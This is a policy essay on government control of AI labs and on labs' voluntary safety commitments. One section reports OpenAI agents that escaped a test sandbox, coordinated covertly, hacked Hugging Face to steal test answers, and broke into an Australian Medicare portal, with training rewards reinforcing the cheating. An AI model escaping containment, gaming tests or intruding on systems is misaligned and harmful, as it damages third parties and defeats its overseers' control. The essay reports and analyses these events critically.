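The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, but the Trump administration rescinded his order. No court appears to have decided whether the act could force a lab to drop restrictions on a model, let alone train a new one to the government's specification.

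The US Commerce Department can use export licensing to forbid a company to send a technology abroad or release it to a foreigner in the United States. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier by designating it a "supply chain risk". There are two such designation powers, and Congress created the older one in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack.

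Licensing would make official permission a condition of training or releasing a model, but the United States has no federal law of this kind. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make labs disclose what their models can do without letting regulators stop a release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed—And How to Address It* proposes licences for training runs above a computing threshold, and a regulator with the power to pause a release if tests show that a model has crossed a line set in advance. The Trump administration went the other way. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving officials early access, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

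Finally, a government can buy a lab or seize it. The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and in June Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading labs. Buying shares in Anthropic would give the government very little control, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold nearly all the votes that matter. Seizing a lab would probably require authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills, even though he said he needed the steel for the Korean War.

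### Two restrictions in a Pentagon contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

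In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on killing people without human supervision and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with Americans' data. The Pentagon thought that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone for permission whenever they needed an exception.

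Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats contradict each other, since Anthropic cannot be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

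Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, so the ban, taken literally, could have cut Anthropic off from the hardware it needed to train and run its models.

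Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but not ban it from the whole government or organise a boycott by contractors.

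The government's technical case had also failed. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a copy of Claude once the Pentagon is running it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other lab's model. Their remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust the company. Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to buy its AI from another company.

Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

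The government had more success with its designation of Anthropic under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

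The two rulings are easier to reconcile technically than legally. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it, though nobody understands these models well enough to be sure that a test would catch a hidden flaw. But the same is true of every lab's models. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

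For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The wider ban and the boycott are unlawful under Lin's ruling, which the government was expected to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

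### Who needed whom

Federal agencies obeyed Trump's post within days. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it still did not accept the two terms. The government had shown that it could hurt a lab badly, at least until a judge intervened, but it had not shown that it could force the lab to agree.

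The US government also found it hard to avoid Anthropic. The company briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model in April, and news outlets soon reported that the NSA and NASA were using it. In May, government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials worked out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by June agencies were "clamoring" for new AI tools and the White House had given them no guidance.

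Replacing Claude in military systems took longer than planned. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days for the change, a period that ended on 1 September. On 10 September Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest was due to follow by October.

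The Pentagon could therefore replace a leading lab in about seven months, but it did so with other companies' models. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and his leverage came from this competition among the labs. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force a lab to cooperate.

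### The legal basis of the June order

Anthropic did obey the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce issued it through an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress they do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application involves.

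The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, applied to all foreigners, although it cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes Russia and China. The letter also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies.

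It is doubtful that either provision covers a chatbot. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

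Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another defence, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. It calls the legal basis plausible, but a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters did not work. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court ruled on it.

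The two sides also disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, which he said Commerce's AI testing centre had carried out. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

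Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave little explanation for easing and then ending the controls. His letter clearing Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" cited "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The letter that ended the controls told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that he said publicly that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. None of this showed other labs how to avoid similar controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers, as Axios noted, so the order may have made a competitor more cautious too.

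Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. It had little choice but to obey in June, because wilfully breaking export law, unlike refusing a contract, is a crime. The government's demand was also much simpler, since Anthropic only had to turn off two products to satisfy Commerce.

### Stopping a lab is the easy part

Deciding when to turn a model off takes a lot of technical knowledge, though turning it off takes none. In June the warning came from Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier. The Cairo Review expects cloud companies to become something like regulators, because they host the models and can spot problems early. They also compete with some labs and own shares in others, so a government that relied on their warnings would need a way to check them.

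Taking over a model would be harder still. The Pentagon could presumably have kept running its copies of Claude against Anthropic's wishes, if it and its cloud providers had been willing to ignore the contract. But nobody can update Claude like ordinary software. A better version requires training a new model, and the people who know how to do that can resign.

### How much freedom Chinese labs have

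China's government has more power over its AI companies than the US government does, and many people in Washington assume it would face none of these problems. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and, in many cases, pass a security assessment, so regulators can block a model before release. The government can also steer computing power, state contracts and data towards the labs it favours, and a Chinese lab could hardly expect to win a lawsuit against the defence ministry.

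The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it makes seizure less necessary. China's leading labs are mostly private companies that need elite engineers, paying customers and room to experiment. A lab that spent its time reporting to officials might lose its best researchers and fall behind, however much computing power the state gave it. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed the place of private firms, but the Party can change the law, so it offers them weak protection.

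There is some evidence of how this works in practice, mostly from press reports with unnamed sources. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. It also reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

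The Chinese government thus seems to have much the same difficulty as the US government. It can forbid a purchase or a trip abroad, but it could not make the Huawei chips work. It has also let DeepSeek and others publish their weights, so neither it nor the companies can recall those models. Perhaps officials think that worldwide use of Chinese models is worth the loss of control.

### The November chip rule

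The US government can also pressure Chinese labs. American export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can import, so some rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

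The rule restricts the supply of chips rather than regulating the Chinese lab, which American courts cannot reach. For example, a Malaysian company that rents much of its capacity to a lab in Beijing must now apply for a licence, find other customers or do without the best American chips. The rule also avoids part of the legal problem with the June order, because a chip is clearly something a company can export.

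Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If they are right, Washington can slow a Chinese lab in a way that Beijing cannot easily prevent. Washington still cannot tell the lab what to build, and the rule gives Beijing another reason to push its labs towards Chinese chips, over which Washington has much less influence.

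### Does every strategic technology end up with the state?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. His reasoning is that a state cannot allow anybody on its territory to hold a weapon stronger than its own, and sufficiently advanced AI would be such a weapon. Once officials believe this, they will take control whatever the law says, because otherwise the country's survival would depend on a private company.

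Nuclear weapons are the best example of state control over a strategic technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on the material for making them, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress relaxed the rules in 1954. By contrast, private companies still build America's fighter jets, though the government pays for them, classifies much of the work and decides which countries may buy them. The government also controlled the export of strong encryption as a munition for years, but it gave up most of those controls around 2000, after the software had spread and American firms had complained about lost sales.

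Governments therefore have not kept tight control in every case, and these cases suggest why. They kept it where the essential material was physical and scarce and had few civilian buyers. AI only partly fits this pattern. Its chips are scarce, but model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and AI has an enormous number of civilian users who would notice if the military took it away.

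In the near future, governments will probably control AI companies much as they control the makers of fighter jets. The Cairo Review expects soft nationalisation, in which a government gains control over a company through contracts, licences, orders and security rules without taking ownership. Officials would first learn what the labs are doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the labs into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. Governments would seize the labs outright only if this failed or a crisis came. Possible triggers include a model with alarming new abilities, a training run that officials learned about too late, an army that could not fight without the technology, or a Chinese breakthrough.

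Even the softer approach has a drawback for Washington, because each sudden intervention gives foreign customers another reason to prefer open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

### One national project?

Some people would go further and merge the leading labs into a single project under government control. The best argument for this is that rival labs have little time for safety work, since each fears that the others will release first. A single project would have no domestic rival and could slow down when a test went badly. It could also protect its weights with military security. Company security has not always been enough. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. Military security can fail too, as it did when the NSA lost its Windows tool. A government project would also be accountable to voters, who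 can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders.

However, a merger would not end the race with China, and might speed it up if Beijing saw the merger as preparation for war. It could also drive away researchers. The leading labs employ many foreigners, who would struggle to get security clearances. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrow export control on model weights could bar some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model from working on it.

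The most serious objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought found the effects on racing and security unclear, and leaned against a single project largely for this reason. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports their view. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers, whereas the director of a national project who refused would lose the job. If a president had the only frontier models, there would also be no competing lab to show the public what those models could do.

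There is a better case for a licensing law that treats all labs alike. In June the government claimed the power to stop a release. The law would grant it that power, but with published standards, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal to a judge. It wouldn't solve the shortage of officials who understand the models, and a president could still pressure the regulator.

### Why a government might not want limits

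These arguments mostly assume that a government would use its control over a lab to make AI safer. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. An intelligence agency that finds flaws this way has the same reason to keep them secret as the NSA had with Windows flaws before 2017.

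The June order restricted foreigners' access to a dangerous capability, and when the government began to relent, it let American organisations back in first. Export controls like this one are designed to preserve a country's advantage, whereas a treaty would make the country limit itself. The more completely Washington controlled its labs, the more a negotiation over frontier AI would resemble the UN's talks on cyber security, in which governments bargained over their own weapons.

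The Atomic Energy Commission had a milder version of this conflict, because it was supposed both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. Critics complained that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety to a separate regulator. An AI treaty would need a similar division, so that the officials who enforce its limits do not work for the agencies that use the models.

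## Do AI companies keep promises that no public body enforces?

An AI lab that polices itself has a purer form of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because the same company builds the model, sells it and decides whether it is safe enough to sell. The labs have made many safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

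In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised to test their models with outside help before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect the weights of unreleased models, and publish what their models could and could not do. The other four commitments covered outsiders' reports of flaws, ways to identify AI-generated content, research on harm to society, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer. Nine more companies signed later; the last was Apple, in July 2024.

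The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which weakens the promise a good deal. But the signatories, eventually 20 in all, included Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, companies that no American regulator could have compelled to join.

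### What the scorecards found

Neither set of commitments came with an inspector, so academics and campaigners have done the checking.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

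A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its weights, because it has selfish reasons to do so whatever it promised, and good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders can verify, which may be quite different from how well the companies behave. Some signatories, such as Adobe, are not frontier labs, which may have lowered the average.

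*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The second omission is more serious, because stopping was the main thing they had promised in Seoul.

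The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. These grades depend more on judgement than the other two sets of scores do, but the experts could consider the companies' conduct as well as their documents.

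Vague wording has also made it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the first version "experimental", replied that it was honouring them. The commitments do not settle whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as deployed.

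All three assessments predate the summer of 2026, which went very badly for OpenAI, the company ranked first or joint first in two of them.

### What OpenAI knew about Hugging Face

How a company handles bad news is better evidence of whether it keeps its promises than its published policies are, because it has a reason to hide the news. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards turned off. The models broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it.

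OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) leaving one another messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

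Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's investigators made the connection on 20 July, after another alarm. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. In August, OpenAI published a long technical report in which it conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, reporting that the company had missed several warning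 signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI reported the incident almost as soon as it knew what had happened, and few companies publish such a detailed account of their own mistakes. But it had little chance of keeping the incident secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

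A less conspicuous victim waited much longer. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in at around 4–5am on 19 June, Australian time. Other accounts say 18 June, probably because it was still that date in the United States.

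OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs that followed the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after learning of the intrusion and 84 days after it happened. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. It described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and said there was no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

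| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June, US time |
| OpenAI knew its model was involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, since the review covered billions of runs. But in July OpenAI had given Hugging Face and the public preliminary findings almost at once, saying it did so to help defenders. Services Australia also needed to fix a hole in its server,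 which OpenAI could have reported without knowing everything its model had done there.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia did not open the email for almost 36 hours, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned it.

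OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and set up a local taskforce on cyber risks from AI (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). It acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). On 6 October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

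Other incidents suggest that the delay was not a single lapse. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Görgen adds that an independent lab, Transluce, and not OpenAI, discovered that the company's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September, after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a protocol for reporting incidents and a list of past ones that left out the Australian case.

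### Which promise did OpenAI break?

An AI company could have kept every written promise and still taken 84 days to tell Australia about the incident at Hugging Face. In 2023 OpenAI promised to share information about risks with governments, but it set no deadline and did not define an incident. The Seoul commitments mainly cover what a company does before it releases a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

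The law had much the same gap. Most data breach laws require the organisation that lost the data to report it, because lawmakers assumed that the intruder would be a criminal who would not. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover a model reading files on a statistics server. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the European Union's rules may not cover the internal model either.

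The consequences OpenAI has faced came from ordinary law and politics. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, other states asked it to preserve documents, and a legal advocacy group sued it under California's anti-hacking law. In Australia, the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### The "morally binding" pact

A week after Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare intrusion, President Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies for lunch and signed an accord with them. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

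Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a committee of its own board review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not specify them. Trump suggested that about ten people might oversee the whole effort.

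Under the pact, as in the American system for company accounts, an outside auditor reports to a committee of the board. But in the American system, the company must also file its accounts with the SEC, a separate body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. A board under the pact could ignore an alarming report and keep it private.

The outside auditor is still an improvement on the earlier pledges, if the companies let it see everything and it is willing to lose a client. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in August for a list of unreported intrusions, it would have learned about the Medicare intrusion a month before Australia did, though the pact would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

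The signatories also agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Earlier that day, Trump had promised that the government would not support guardrails. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### A private regulator without a government behind it

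OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

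The labs' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes detailed rules, examines firms, and fines or expels those that misbehave. It can do this because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to it, and because the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Expulsion puts a broker out of business, but a lab that clashed with the Standards Authority could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

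The labs had wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. Without the order, no government backs the Authority's decisions, and nobody has set out what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

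The Authority's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, although the standards could cover their models later if those became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders would write standards that keep smaller rivals out. Others want the Authority to run its own tests because the Commerce Department's testing centre may not have the resources to do enough. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, a similar industry group from 2023, doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond to public worry.

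The Authority could still be useful for incident reporting. A common definition, a deadline and an address for reports would have removed most of OpenAI's excuses in Australia. The labs could agree on these in a few weeks.

### The pacing proposals of November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each made an offer that went beyond testing and reporting. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

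Anthropic's training delay is more convincing than a promise about the future because the company itself bears the burden. But the delay's estimated effect is small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so each day of delay would buy an hour or two. Anthropic's smaller-scale research will continue in the meantime.

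Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

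Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum that no lab could go below without permission.

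Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that tends to improve steadily as labs train larger models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab at the limit could stop improving text prediction and rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The model might become a much better hacker while its perplexity stayed the same. It would be unfortunate to encourage this, since OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that rewards during training had reinforced some of the models' cheating.

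| Arrangement | Who checks? | Who receives reports? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No official body, so researchers score public documents | The public and, in general terms, governments | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The same | The public, and home governments for some sensitive details | Bad publicity |
| White House pact, September 2026 | An auditor that the company hires | A committee of the company's board | Unspecified "consequences" |
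| Standards Authority, planned | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps its own testers | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | The public, if Anthropic announces a change | Nothing beyond criticism |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Holding back alone

A lab that slows down alone may just lose its lead to a lab that cares less about safety. A six-week delay could halve a three-month lead. Labs have said openly that this affects what they will promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone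 while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic's change is the most awkward evidence for supporters of voluntary rules. The company had built its reputation on safety, yet it dropped its hardest promise as the promise was becoming expensive, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Nine months later it decided to delay a model, which shows that it was still willing to hold back, but on terms it could change at any time. OpenAI also postponed its Astra model on its own initiative after the Hugging Face attack, and it halted another model's rollout the day before the White House lunch.

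Amir (2026), in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, makes a related argument about states. A pause requires each country to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same, so it fails as soon as one suspects another of cheating. He thinks countries should focus on restraints that benefit each of them whatever the others do, such as keeping a human in charge of lethal weapons. This distinction applies fairly well to companies. A lab benefits from protecting its model weights from thieves even if its rivals are careless, but it benefits from disclosing that its agents broke into a government website only if its customers and regulators would judge it more harshly for staying silent.

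### Holding back together

Labs could avoid this problem by all slowing down at once, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the three leading labs not to sell anything better than a certain model would be an obvious target for an antitrust case.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to make a claim of conspiracy plausible. A signed agreement on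 perplexity limits would give the subscribers direct evidence of an agreement, which they may now lack.

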